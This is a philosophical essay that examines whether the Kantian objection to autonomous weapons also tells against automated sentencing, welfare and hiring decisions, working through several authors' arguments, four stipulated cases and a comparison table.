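# Whether the Kantian objection to killing by algorithm extends to sentencing, welfare and hiring

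## The objection to killing by machine and the question it raises

The Kantian objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine that selects and kills a human being fails to respect him as a person, whatever the outcome. Many people oppose such weapons because they expect them to hit the wrong targets or make wars easier to start. The Kantian objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake and always obeyed the laws of war.

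The objection is called Kantian after Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was the first major Western philosopher to make respect for persons central to moral theory. The objection itself is recent and developed alongside the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, finds it in a 2012 article by Peter Asaro, a 2014 report by Bonnie Docherty for Human Rights Watch, and the work of Christof Heyns, who was the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns warned of "death by algorithm". States have discussed these weapons at UN meetings since 2014.

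Courts, welfare offices and employers also use computer systems to make decisions about people, though these decisions don't kill anyone. But if the objection to the weapon is that no one considered its target as a person, the same objection may apply when a program sentences a prisoner. Heyns drew that conclusion himself. Sharkey reports that he wanted "meaningful human control" to guide the use of artificial intelligence in general, with weapons as the pivotal test case. Others may think that killing is different. Deciding between these views requires working out what Kant forbids.

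### Persons, prices and means

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant divides beings into things and persons. Things lack reason and have only relative worth, as means to what somebody wants. Persons are rational and therefore ends in themselves, which means their existence limits what anyone else may choose to do. From this Kant derives what philosophers call the formula of humanity, which requires everyone to use humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here means the capacity to set ends and reason about how to reach them, not membership of the human species.

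Kant also distinguishes price from dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas dignity is a worth that has no equivalent. He reserves dignity for morality and for humanity so far as it is capable of morality. He grounds it in autonomy, a word that causes confusion in debates about autonomous weapons. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that Kant meant the capacity to govern one's conduct by universal moral principles, which is more than the freedom to make one's own choices.

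A Kantian can object to a decision that turned out well because dignity has no equivalent, so no gain elsewhere can make up for violating it. A defender of autonomous weapons therefore cannot answer the objection by pointing to fewer civilian deaths; he has to show that the weapons violate nobody's dignity. Kant also says the worth of moral principles lies in the maxims people act on (their own rules for acting), not in the effects. In the same pages, however, he says that skill and industry in labour have a market price, so an employer who ranks applicants by skill is comparing things that people may properly compare.

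The formula forbids using people merely as means, but it allows using them in other ways. *Treating Persons as Means*, Samuel Kerstein's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of customers who use waiters to get a meal and waiters who use customers to get tips. Kant illustrates the wrong with a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he cannot keep. Kant argues that the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way, and so cannot share the end of the action.

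Philosophers disagree about what "cannot" means here. On one reading, it is logically impossible to lend money while sharing the borrower's aim of never repaying it. On another, proposed by Christine Korsgaard, the lie prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to that aim. On a third, the lender would be irrational to share an aim that defeats his own. There are awkward cases for each reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain. Their secrecy prevents him from choosing whether to help, yet it seems harsh to accuse them of treating him merely as a means.

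Two points in this literature matter more for machine decisions than the choice of reading. The person's actual agreement cannot be the whole test, since hardly any convict agrees to his sentence. Kant objects in a footnote that the ancient rule against doing to others what one would not want done to oneself would let a criminal argue against the judge who punishes him. *Never Merely as a Means*, an article on the role of consent in the formula, argues that accounts built on consent alone fail because some of the duties involved do not depend on consent.

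The people in question also might not serve as means to anything. Suppose an usher at a concert pushes a spectator aside to reach a child who is about to fall from the balcony. She treats the spectator as an obstacle, but on one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy she does not use him, because his presence contributes nothing to her end. A soldier whom a weapon removes from the battlefield and an applicant whom a screening program drops from a list both look more like the spectator than like the deceived lender. If these cases involve a Kantian wrong, it probably lies in breaking the other half of the formula, the command to treat people always as ends. One can break that half without using anybody, for example by treating someone with contempt.

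### Recognition respect

Someone who breaks the command in this way lacks what the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in 1977, called recognition respect. To have recognition respect for a thing is to give proper weight to some fact about it when deciding how to act. People can have it for a law or for a friend's feelings. Recognition respect for persons gives proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. Darwall distinguished it from appraisal respect, which is esteem for a person's merits. A judge may think very little of the man in the dock and still owe him recognition respect in full.

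Recognition respect depends on how someone deliberates, not on the outcome. Sylvan (2012) illustrates this with speed limits in *The Foundations of Epistemic Kantianism*, a paper mainly about respect for truth. A driver whose car malfunctions and breaks the limit, though she tries everything to slow it down, shows no lack of respect for the limit. Another driver does 24 miles an hour in a 25 zone only because David Bowie was 24 when he wrote the song that is playing. She conforms to the limit, but it played no part in her thinking.

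An accurate machine resembles the second driver in that its output fits the rule, but no one has deliberated about the person affected. The comparison is slightly inexact because engineers can build the machine to track the rule, in which case the fit is no accident. Even then, the Kantian objects to the lack of deliberation.

An objection based on this account of respect faces two difficulties. First, "proper weight" is already a moral term. If respecting a person just means weighing her personhood as one ought, everybody agrees that one ought to do it, and the claim is empty until the objector explains what the weighing consists in and why a machine cannot do it. Second, respect may not be what a person most needs from a decision. Sylvan observes that it hardly matters why drivers obey speed limits so long as they reliably do. If someone's life is in danger, one should save her even if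 the rescue shows disrespect for her dignity. So for any given decision, a critic can reply that the person has a claim to the right result, delivered reliably, rather than to respect.

### The argument and its open term

The objection can now take the form of a short argument.

1. Only someone able to recognise a person as a person may make a decision of kind K about that person.
2. No machine is able to recognise a person as a person.
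3. Therefore a machine's decision of kind K wrongs the person, even if the decision is correct.

"Recognise" here has Darwall's sense, in which a camera that matches faces recognises no one. The conclusion is also shorthand, since only people do wrong, and the wrongdoer would be whoever left the decision to the machine.

Docherty defends the claim about machines by saying that an inanimate thing cannot truly respect the value of a life or comprehend its loss. Sharkey, a computer scientist, doubts that machines will ever acquire the moral understanding they would need. This can be disputed, and more easily as the systems improve. But the dispute doesn't help decide how far the objection extends, because the claim is either true for all these decisions or false for all of them. If a machine cannot recognise the soldier it fires on, it cannot recognise the job applicant either, and a machine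 that could recognise the applicant could presumably recognise the soldier.

The remaining question is what K contains. If K contains only decisions to kill, the objection applies only to weapons. If K contains every decision that does someone grave harm, the objection also covers prison sentences and some refusals of benefits. If K contains decisions that judge a person's conduct, the objection covers prison sentences but perhaps not air strikes, because an enemy soldier may have done nothing wrong. If K contains every decision about a person, the objection covers job rejections, but also many trivial decisions that nobody minds leaving to a computer.

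An objector cannot simply pick one of these. He must give a reason why it matters who makes the decisions he puts in K, and then accept whatever else that reason covers. It is not enough that killing destroys the victim's capacity to choose anything ever again, because, as Pop replies on the ICRC blog, a missile fired by a human being does the same. That reason sets killing apart whether a human or a machine decides. Asaro holds that justice requires a human being to consider the evidence, weigh alternative interpretations and reach an informed opinion. This does bear on who decides, but it applies to a criminal court at least as well as to a battlefield.

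### Weapons, programs and people

Autonomous weapons are usually defined much as the US Department of Defense defined them in 2012, as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch includes the phrase "without meaningful human control" in its definition, but this builds part of the moral objection into the term. The handbook entry *Warfare* (2026) sorts weapons by the human's role in using them. A pistol is "in the loop" because it does nothing until someone pulls the trigger. An "on the loop" weapon has some discretion, but a person is still crucial to the process, as with a self-aiming rifle that times its shot at a target its owner has selected. "Out of the loop" weapons select and engage targets on their own. They need not be intelligent, since they include a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area, even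 though a commander can switch it off.

Outside war, the corresponding term is *automated decision*, meaning a decision about a particular person in which a computer system determines what is decided. The decision is *solely automated* if it takes effect without meaningful human involvement in the individual case. A *decision support* system gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally decides. The distinction is less firm than these definitions suggest, because an official who approves whatever the system recommends may be deciding only formally. In *human review*, a person with the power to change an automated decision examines it. A *right to a human decision* is a legal or moral claim to have a person decide one's case, or at least review it. European data protection law contains a version of this right.

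A learned model is a system that engineers fitted to data instead of writing out its rules. Whether a system is learned is separate from whether it decides alone. A program that checks a claim against conditions in a statute may make solely automated decisions without being a learned model, while a learned model may only advise a judge. The difference between written rules and learned models could matter to a Kantian, because when a legislature writes a rule, someone has at least thought about people in that position, though not about this person. It is less clear that anyone has done so for a learned model's decisions.

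### What the objection leaves out

Most complaints about automated decisions don't depend on who or what decides, so they can be made against human deciders too. Suppose a court keeps a man in prison longer because of the neighbourhood he comes from. He can object to the ground of the decision, meaning the reason on which it rests, by arguing that a person's neighbourhood is no reason to imprison anybody. His objection is just as good against a human judge who reasons the same way. A complaint about error is that the decision was mistaken, and a complaint about bias is that the system treats members of some group worse without justification, for instance by making more mistakes about them.

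An objection to the decider is a complaint about who or what made a decision, and it remains even when the outcome is correct. One can test for it by imagining that a conscientious human reached the same outcome for the same reason. If the complaint is just as strong, it was about something else. Sharkey sorts the case against autonomous weapons into arguments about what the technology can do, arguments that human judgement ought to govern killing, and arguments about the effects on war and peace. Only the arguments about human judgement can contain an objection to the decider. Sharkey puts most weight on what the technology cannot do, such as telling civilians from combatants, and that argument no longer applies once the machine decides correctly.

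Four cases separate the complaints. In each, the outcome is correct, the system bases it on a legitimate ground, and there is no bias.

- **The combatant.** An autonomous weapon patrols a stretch of front, selects an enemy soldier and kills him. He was a lawful target, he was neither wounded nor surrendering, and no civilian came to harm. A careful commander with the same information would have ordered the strike.
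- **The offender.** A court convicts a man of burglary after a fair trial. A learned model then fixes his sentence at three years, and no judge considers it. Three years is what a good judge would have given him, for the same reasons.
- **The claimant.** A woman applies for a disability benefit. A computer system compares her application with the conditions in the law and refuses it, and no official looks at the file. She does not meet the conditions.
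- **The applicant.** A screening tool rejects a candidate for a job before anyone at the firm has read her application. The people who reached the interview were better qualified.

A "correct" decision here has the right outcome and the right reasons, whether or not the right kind of decider made it. If "correct" also covered who ought to decide, the cases would assume an answer to the question, since someone who thinks that only a judge can give a proper sentence would deny that the offender's sentence was correct. The cases are also idealized, and anyone who feels uneasy about the offender may be thinking of real sentencing tools and their mistakes, even though the sentence is stipulated to be correct.

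The four cases differ in more than the size of the loss. The combatant loses his life, but nobody has to blame him for anything. The offender lives, but his sentence condemns what he did. The claimant asked the state for a benefit it would have owed her if she had met the conditions, while the applicant wanted a job the firm did not owe anyone.

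## What exactly is said to be wrong, and whether it depends on killing

Writers who think that killing by machine disrespects the victim disagree about what the disrespect is. Some say that nobody decided on his death. Others say that the machine had no reasons for killing him, that it treated him as data, or that nobody carried the moral weight of the decision. One author denies that the victim's dignity suffers at all, and thinks that people who hand such decisions to machines damage their own dignity. Who decides matters for a different reason on each view, so each view places different decisions in K. To find out how far a view extends, one can take the premise it depends on, replace the combatant with an offender, a claimant or an applicant, and see whether the premise is still true.

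### Nobody decides

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes more to defenders of autonomous weapons than most critics do. He grants that such a weapon, used in a confined area against ships, tanks or aircraft, might tell lawful from unlawful targets more reliably than people can. He therefore needs an objection that applies even to a reliable weapon, and he draws it from "War and Massacre", the philosopher Thomas Nagel's article on the moral foundations of the rules for fighting wars.

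Nagel holds that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise that he is its object. Sparrow calls this an interpersonal relationship and thinks that soldiers can have it even with people they kill. A soldier who asks whether the person in front of him is a civilian acknowledges that person's humanity, because he grants that the person may have a right not to be attacked. The relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon launches the attack. Sparrow writes that, in a fundamental sense, "there is no one who decides" whether the target lives or dies.

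Sparrow then raises a doubt about his own argument, which treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing. The officer's relationship to the people it kills might then meet Nagel's requirement, even though he does not know who they will be. Sparrow adds that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the harder it is to believe it passes on the officer's intention. But he suspects this point requires a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons will have. A reply to him, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference between these robots and accepted weapons "illusory".

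Sparrow therefore relies on convention instead. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and societies partly decide what counts as mutilation. He interprets public hostility to killer robots in the same way. People feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, so an officer who does it stands in a relationship of disrespect to the victims. According to its title, his later essay *Robots and Respect Revisited* moves "from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations", which extends the argument to larger undertakings but still within war.

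Nagel's principle covers anything that one person intentionally does to another, including imprisonment as well as killing. The people who tried and convicted the offender did address him as a subject. But nobody decided that he should serve three years, so the premise holds for his sentence.

In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who works on military ethics, applies Sparrow's argument to a machine judge. Such a machine might consider more data than a human judge could, but it could not put itself in the defendant's place and ask whether it would have done the same. A human judge can also discover during the hearing what is relevant to the case, while a machine is limited to what its designers decided on beforehand. Pfaff thinks the human judge's discretion makes room for mercy. He holds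 that the machine's judgement seems wrong even when it is correct. He then extends the argument from sentencing to weapons, reasoning that if it seems wrong to punish people on a machine's judgement, it seems even more wrong to kill them on one.

Pfaff's argument is partly about outcomes. A merciful judge passes a lighter sentence, so a defendant who loses the chance of mercy may complain that his sentence is too long. The offender can't make this complaint, because a good judge would also have given him three years. He can only complain that nobody considered showing him mercy. That is an objection to the decider, but a smaller one than Pfaff's description suggests.

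Pfaff ultimately defends autonomous weapons, using a principle from the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum: if a rule sometimes works to a person's advantage and never to his disadvantage, those who follow it act for his sake. A weapon that killed fewer people out of rage, revenge or fatigue, and exposed nobody to more risk, would meet this condition. Sending it would show respect for people in the area even though the machine breaks the relationship that Sparrow describes. By the same reasoning, officials who adopted a sentencing model would be acting for defendants' sake if it spared some of them an excessive sentence and never treated anyone more harshly than a judge would have. Nagel would probably not accept this, because he asks for an attitude to the man himself, and acting for the sake of defendants in general is an attitude to their situation.

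Nagel's wording fits the claimant and the applicant less well. The benefits office and the firm decline to do something *for* these women, which is not obviously the same as doing something *to* them. But both women wrote to somebody to ask for something, which the combatant never did, and it is odd to think that asking a question weakens a person's claim to an answer from somebody.

Sparrow's own doubt about tools gives the benefits office a better defence. The legislature decided that people who do not meet the conditions get no benefit, and the program carries out that decision more faithfully than a weapon carries out an officer's, because the program's output follows from the conditions. The firm could make a similar defence if a manager chose the screening criteria, but not if the tool worked them out from data on past employees.

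If the wrong is only conventional, the answer depends on what people in a given society consider an insult. Sparrow's evidence is a survey about robots that kill. It gives no reason to think that a computer's refusal of a benefit also counts as treating someone like vermin, though it doesn't rule this out.

### The machine has no reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) share the common aversion to autonomous weapons but think philosophers have mostly defended it badly. They offer two objections of their own to these weapons.

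One of Purves and colleagues' objections is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules from which a computer could work out the right answer. They claim support for this from most schools of ethics. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill wrote that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. Kantians need judgement to identify the maxim someone is acting on and to fulfil duties that leave latitude. On a common view of method in ethics, people go back and forth between general principles and intuitions about particular cases, adjusting each until they fit. Purves and colleagues think that moral judgement requires this ability, or the ability to see certain facts as moral considerations, or moral imagination, or experiences of a particular kind, and that no machine can have any of these. They distinguish the resulting moral mistakes from empirical mistakes, such as taking an umbrella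 for a rifle, and practical ones, such as reacting too late. Machines may well make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do.

This objection does not apply to the four cases if it is read as a prediction that machines will go wrong. If three years is the right sentence, the offender cannot complain that the model lacked the judgement to find it. The point about rules also fits learned models poorly, since engineers do not write down the patterns these models follow. The objection does give a reason to expect more trouble from real sentencing tools than from programs that check whether someone qualifies for a benefit, because sentencing leaves more to judgement.

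Purves and colleagues' other objection applies even if the machine gets everything right. Imagine a soldier who fights out of racial hatred but kills only lawful targets. His motive seems to count against what he does, even though a good soldier would have killed the same people. Or imagine a sociopath who also kills only lawful targets but is not moved by moral reasons at all. They think there is something wrong with sending him to war. They grant that armies cannot always keep sociopaths out, but they see a moral difference between that and a state deploying large numbers of them as a matter of policy.

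An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath more than the racist because, like the sociopath, it has no bad reasons. On one philosophical account, taking something as a reason means having a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of acting. On another, it means finding the thing salient when thinking about the action. The three philosophers argue that a machine can do neither. Their argument therefore relies on the premise that whoever makes certain decisions must make them for the right reasons.

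The four cases don't answer this, even though each decision rests on a legitimate ground. The burglary affects the sentencing model's output as it should, but on this view it is no more a reason for the model than low pressure is for a barometer.

We can test the premise on sentencing by imagining a sociopathic judge who passes the right sentence every time but is unmoved by what a burglary did to the victims or by what prison will do to the burglar. If it is wrong for a state to staff its army with sociopaths, it is hard to see why it would be all right to staff its courts with them. Purves and colleagues discuss a case outside war when they remark that we judge a police officer by her intentions even when she acts as part of her official duties. A judge also acts officially, so the remark seems to apply to him too.

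It is less clear that the claimant needs anyone to have reasons. Suppose a bored official correctly refuses her application while thinking about his lunch. Most people would say he owed her an accurate application of the conditions and she got it. The case would be different if he despised disabled people, but that is because contempt is a bad reason, and the program has no reasons.

The job applicant's case is even weaker. A recruiter who picks the best candidate purely because it will make the firm money does nothing wrong, so his decision doesn't require moral reasons. The screening tool's lack of moral reasons therefore doesn't distinguish it from an acceptable recruiter.

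Purves and colleagues hold that there is a strong *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, against using autonomous weapons to make life-and-death decisions. A large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it, but dignity in Kant's sense does not allow such a trade. The restriction to life and death also does not follow from their premise about reasons, since people can do many things besides killing for the wrong reasons.

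They use driverless cars to test how far the argument goes. They write that it would be a virtue in an objection to weapons if it did not also condemn peaceful machines, but they do not require this. Cars are a hard test because a car might have to select which of two people to hit, yet they do not condemn driverless cars. They point out that the benefit of these cars would come from avoiding empirical and practical mistakes, and that a passenger still picks the destination and may be able to take back control. Neither point shows that a car would have reasons for selecting one victim over another. So the objection seems to apply to the car as well, but to be outweighed by safer roads.

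Purves and colleagues also discuss a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. They accept that it would be open to an objection that an ordinary mine escapes, because only the discriminating mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that it would still be better than the ordinary mine at sparing civilians. The claimant's program is like the ordinary mine in that it chooses nothing. It only compares her answers with conditions that somebody else set. The model that sets the offender's sentence, however, settles something that the law had left open. If Purves and colleagues are right about how the mines differ, the offender has an objection that the claimant lacks.

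### The person becomes data

An autonomous weapon measures a body's weight, heat or movement and attacks if the readings match a stored target profile. *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), a campaign paper by Catherine Connolly for Stop Killer Robots, says that the weapon senses a collection of data points and does not see a human being. Connolly uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for the process of reducing people to data, which is then used to make decisions or take actions that harm their lives. She places weapons at the severe end of a scale that also includes exam grades, loans, welfare benefits, arrests and prison sentences.

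The harms she lists on the rest of the scale are mostly mistakes and bias: an unfair grade, a wrongly denied benefit, a false accusation of fraud, the arrest of the wrong person. The claimant in the stipulated case suffered none of these, because she did not meet the conditions. If the charge of dehumanisation still applies to her, it must be simply because someone reduced her to data. Stop Killer Robots claims only that this increases the risk of dehumanising and harming people, not that it is always wrong.

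Asaro and Heyns, who supplied much of the language of dignity in this debate, say more about why a machine's decision would be disrespectful even when it is accurate. In the Leiden doctoral dissertation *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) reports Asaro's view that people deserve respect before they lose their rights, and that a program's calculations cannot provide that respect because they are not a human review. Asaro adds that because death is irrevocable, the person who dies deserves a valid reason.

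Heyns turned this thought into a legal argument. He held that a machine's decision about who lives or dies is inherently arbitrary, because human rights law implicitly requires the final decision to use lethal force to be reasonable and made by a human. Saxon thinks Heyns offered little support for this. Heyns's argument covers only killing, whereas Asaro's premise about respect covers rights in general. Prison takes away an offender's right to liberty, so Asaro's premise applies to sentencing without modification. It is doubtful that the premise applies to a welfare claimant, who had no right to the benefit, and even more doubtful that it applies to a job applicant. At most, each could claim a right to fair consideration.

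Saxon rejects Asaro's argument even for weapons. He points out that the law of war lets combatants kill one another without giving reasons, and that human beings have always done so. In his view, dignity depends on how people are treated and why, "not who or what is treating us". In effect, he denies that anyone can object on the victim's behalf to who or what makes the decision. He also cites courts that treat death and indignity as separate matters. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity, and the European Court of Human Rights examines degrading treatment separately from the right to life. Saxon infers that worries about degradation make sense only while the person is alive.

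He doesn't discuss what that inference implies outside war. The offender will serve three years knowing that nobody considered whether he should, and the claimant and the applicant will live on after being refused. If only the living can suffer indignity, all three are in a better position to complain of it than the combatant is. They would still have to show, against Saxon, that indignity can depend on who decides.

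European writers on regulation often express the complaint about data through the "object formula", which forbids treating a person as a mere object for other people's goals. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) applies it to systems that predict whether someone will repay a loan, commit another crime or make a good employee. These systems sort people into categories built from data about others and ignore what is individual about each person. The paper adds that an algorithm cannot give reasons for its decision, which matters to someone who wants to contest it.

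Orwat and colleagues concede that data processing treats people as numbers even when a human being then decides, and that nobody has yet worked out criteria for when an automated decision violates dignity. They think full automation differs in that the decision-maker usually takes in no further information about the person and her situation. They suggest that a prohibition might apply either when nobody can explain the criteria and their weights to the person affected, or when the decision concerns goods essential to a decent life. Liberty would surely be among these goods, and a disability benefit might be too. A particular job probably would not be, although access to any job at all might be.

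The complaint about data can mean two things, and it applies to different cases depending on which is meant. One is that the decision rests on facts about other people. A job applicant can make this complaint if the tool scored her by how past employees with similar records turned out, and an offender can if the model used the reoffending rates of men like him. Orwat and colleagues report that a Finnish tribunal faulted an automated credit decision both for using protected characteristics and for judging one person's creditworthiness by statistics about others. But this is an objection to the basis of the decision, so a loan applicant could equally make it against a bank manager who reasons from the same statistics. It also doesn't apply to the welfare claimant, whose program looked only at her own circumstances.

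The complaint may instead mean that the decision rests on data rather than on an encounter with the person. On that reading it covers all four cases, but it also covers an official who decides from a paper file and a recruiter who reads a stack of applications. Anyone who accepts the official's decision but not the program's must identify something the official adds to the file. If the difference is that the official decides, or that he has reasons, the complaint about data becomes one of the objections already discussed.

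### Nobody bears the moral weight

Most of these arguments began with weapons and reached courts later, if at all. Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), starts with judges and doctors. She thinks they differ from soldiers and drivers in that they seldom have to decide in an instant and already have a relationship with the people concerned. A doctor has duties of care to her patients, and a judge owes justice and respect to the defendants in his courtroom. Susienka's examples are a sentence of life in prison and a refusal to cover a life-saving treatment. She argues that handing such decisions to a machine risks degrading the person's dignity, even if human experts would agree with all of them.

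To bear the moral weight of a decision, in her sense, someone has to endorse it *for this person*, knowing what it will mean for that person's life, and take responsibility for carrying it out. She distinguishes this from the problem of whom to blame for a machine's mistake. In her cases there may be no mistake and nobody to blame, but the judge has not taken up his responsibility, as he owed it to the defendant to do. When nobody bears the weight, or so many people share it that no one feels it, the defendant does not get recognition respect.

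Susienka argues that no machine can take the judge's place here, because machines lack self-consciousness and emotion and do not share the vulnerability that lets one human being feel compassion for another. Even if a machine treated all defendants alike, she argues, that would not amount to another human being recognising each of them as a moral equal. Having a judge read out the machine's sentence would not help either, because someone who reports a conclusion has not made it his own.

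It is unclear how much feeling Susienka requires. She writes that a life-changing decision about someone "ought not leave us cold". If bearing the weight of a decision means being moved by it, a tired judge who feels nothing as he passes his twentieth sentence of the week fails to bear it. His prisoner then has the same complaint as an offender sentenced by a model, so the complaint is not about machines. If bearing the weight only means accepting responsibility, a minister who introduces the sentencing model and promises to answer for it might qualify, which Susienka would presumably deny. Her demand that someone endorse the decision for this particular person requires more than accepting responsibility, but it does not require being moved. The tired judge can therefore meet it, while the minister cannot, having never heard of the offender. A judge could also meet it with a model's help,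 provided that he considered its proposal and would have refused to pass a sentence he thought wrong.

On this reading the offender is the central case, and the claimant comes close to it. An official has duties to the claimant that come with his role, and losing a disability benefit may change her life almost as much as losing medical cover. Susienka's argument concerns only high-stakes decisions, so it would not cover a claim worth a few euros. She expects these decisions to involve liberty, health and relationships, and leaves the exact boundary to public debate. The job applicant fits less well, because she has no prior relationship with the firm and one rejection usually does not decide the course of her life. Susienka mentions hiring only as an example of bias.

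Although the combatant has the most at stake, the soldier on the other side is not his judge or his doctor and owes him no special care. Susienka's argument may still apply to him, since she thinks that recognition respect is owed to people simply as people. But her central cases are so strong because the person affected is owed special care, and the combatant is not. An objector who relied on her account would therefore find it easier to condemn the automated sentence than the autonomous weapon.

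She says that a machine's decision may sometimes be the best option all things considered, despite this loss. A person whom courts have treated with prejudice may prefer a machine, and should perhaps be allowed to have one. She is therefore defending a right that its holder can waive. It is harder to see dignity in Kant's sense as something a person can waive. If sentencing an offender by machine meant treating him as less than a person, his consent would not obviously make it acceptable.

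Another of her arguments does not depend on moral weight. She again objects to the ground on which people are judged, such as their postcode or what their parents did, and says that a person deserves a judgement about their own case, not a report about people who resemble them.

### Those who delegate degrade themselves

Saxon argues that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the living, above all the people who would otherwise have made the decisions, but not the dignity of the people the weapons lawfully kill. He writes that people need to exercise reason, and that they develop good judgement by reflecting on their own experience and that of others. He expects autonomous weapons to fight too fast for commanders to do either. Commanders will lose practice in judging, then the ability to notice when they ought to step in, and with these part of their autonomy and their capacity to respect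 other people's rights. Saxon accepts that keeping the decision with human soldiers may sometimes lead to more deaths, but he follows Heyns in thinking that dignity can sometimes outweigh even the right to life.

He accepts some delegation. An autopilot that holds an altitude and a car that keeps to a speed limit follow "mechanical" rules that require little human thought, but weapons have to apply complex and sometimes contradictory principles in changing circumstances. His argument therefore relies on the premise that people must themselves make the decisions that call for reasoning about important values.

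Killing is one such decision, and sentencing is another. A judge must weigh the gravity of the offence, the circumstances of the offender and the purposes of punishment, and these may conflict. Saxon's point about tempo does not apply to courts, which do not work at the speed of an air battle, but judges who never pass sentence would presumably still lose the skill.

Susienka makes this argument about courts. When a judge has to apply a law to someone, she says, it remains an open question whether the law is good, and a judge who feels the weight of a sentence has cause to ask whether the punishment is proportionate. She extends the point to citizens. Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, she argues that people who let machines decide for them come to feel they have no part in governing their society.

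Under Saxon's distinction, the claimant's case is mechanical as long as eligibility depends on things like a date of birth or a record of contributions. A condition such as being unable to work is different, because someone must judge what a person can reasonably be expected to do. Hiring also takes judgement, but ranking candidates rarely involves values as important as those that concern Saxon. It would be an exaggeration to say that a manager who never reads applications has lost part of her dignity.

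In a footnote, Saxon reports a reply from the philosopher Dan Zupan, who suggests that a soldier who suspends his private judgement of others may show moral humility, since he admits that he could be mistaken. A judge who defers to a model because it is fairer than he is could claim the same humility. Saxon might answer that humility about one's judgement is a reason to improve it, and that a judge who always defers gives up trying to improve his.

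The argument also differs from the others in treating the officer, the judge or the public as the wronged party, rather than the combatant, the offender, the claimant or the applicant. Kant's formula covers this, since it includes one's own humanity. But the argument does not support the conclusion that a machine's decision wrongs the person it is about, or that this person has a right to a human decision. It also concerns practices more than single decisions. One automated sentence a year would do little harm to a judge's abilities, and Susienka concedes that the damage may be less acute in an isolated case, though she thinks there is a problem even then.

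### Where the premises stop

Only Heyns's legal argument has a premise about killing, and Heyns himself did not want to limit the objection to weapons. Purves and colleagues limit their conclusion to life-and-death decisions but do not derive that limit from their premise. The other arguments would need a further reason to apply only to killing. But none of them covers every case: they apply most readily to offenders being sentenced and are weaker for welfare claimants and job applicants, except where they rest on the use of data and so become objections to the grounds for the decision.

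In the table, a name in a cell means that the author applies the argument to that kind of decision. "Inferred" means that the conclusion follows from the premise but the author does not draw it.

| What is wrong | Combatant | Offender | Claimant | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody decides | Holds if the weapon is more than a tool; otherwise by convention (Sparrow) | Holds (Pfaff) | Doubtful, since the legislature decided (inferred) | Doubtful, unless the tool found its own criteria (inferred) |
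| The machine has no reasons | Holds, but can be outweighed (Purves and colleagues) | Holds (inferred) | Probably fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
| The person becomes data | Holds (Stop Killer Robots) | Holds (Stop Killer Robots; Orwat and colleagues), partly as an objection to the ground | Named on the scale (Stop Killer Robots), but only for wrongful refusals; doubtful for a correct one (inferred) | Holds (Orwat and colleagues), mainly as an objection to the ground |
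| Nobody bears the moral weight | Holds in part: high stakes, no special relationship (inferred) | Holds (Susienka) | Holds if the stakes are high (inferred) | Probably fails (inferred) |
| Those who delegate degrade themselves | Holds, but the victim is not the one wronged (Saxon) | Holds for judges and citizens (Susienka) | Fails where the conditions are mechanical (inferred) | Weak at best (inferred) |

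## Whether killing is a special case

Someone who objects to autonomous weapons but not to algorithms in courts and benefits offices needs a premise about how killing differs. Heyns's legal argument has one but gives it little support. One better attempt starts from the fact that the dead cannot appeal, another from the fact that killing removes the person who was owed respect, and a third, more elaborate one from what opposing soldiers owe each other.

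### No appeal from the dead

A claimant whom a computer refuses can ask a person to look at her file. A dead soldier cannot ask for anything.

The argument is most obviously about mistakes, since an official can correct a wrongful refusal but nobody can correct a wrongful killing. That is also true of killings by snipers and hangmen, and it doesn't help with the four cases, in which there is nothing to correct. The argument supports an objection to the decider only if review does some good even when the official confirms the refusal. It may do so if the claimant's complaint was that nobody had considered her case, because an official who reads the file and agrees with the computer has now considered it. Later review might therefore cure the complaint, provided that the official really looks at the file instead of just countersigning and that the claimant is still alive.

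Suppose a model detains a man before his trial, and four months later a judge reviews the case and finds that the detention was right all along. The man has still spent four months in a cell without anyone having decided to put him there, and the judge's review can't change that. Or suppose a woman's benefit stops by mistake, she falls behind with the rent, and her landlord evicts her. The office then reverses its decision completely, restoring the benefit and paying the arrears, but another family is already living in her flat.

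Death rules out changing the decision, undoing the harm and hearing the person. The months in custody and the eviction show that undoing the harm is often impossible for the living too, so only the loss of a hearing is unique to death. But the combatant would not have got a hearing from a human enemy either, since a soldier shot by a sniper from half a mile away has no more chance to speak than one shot by a machine.

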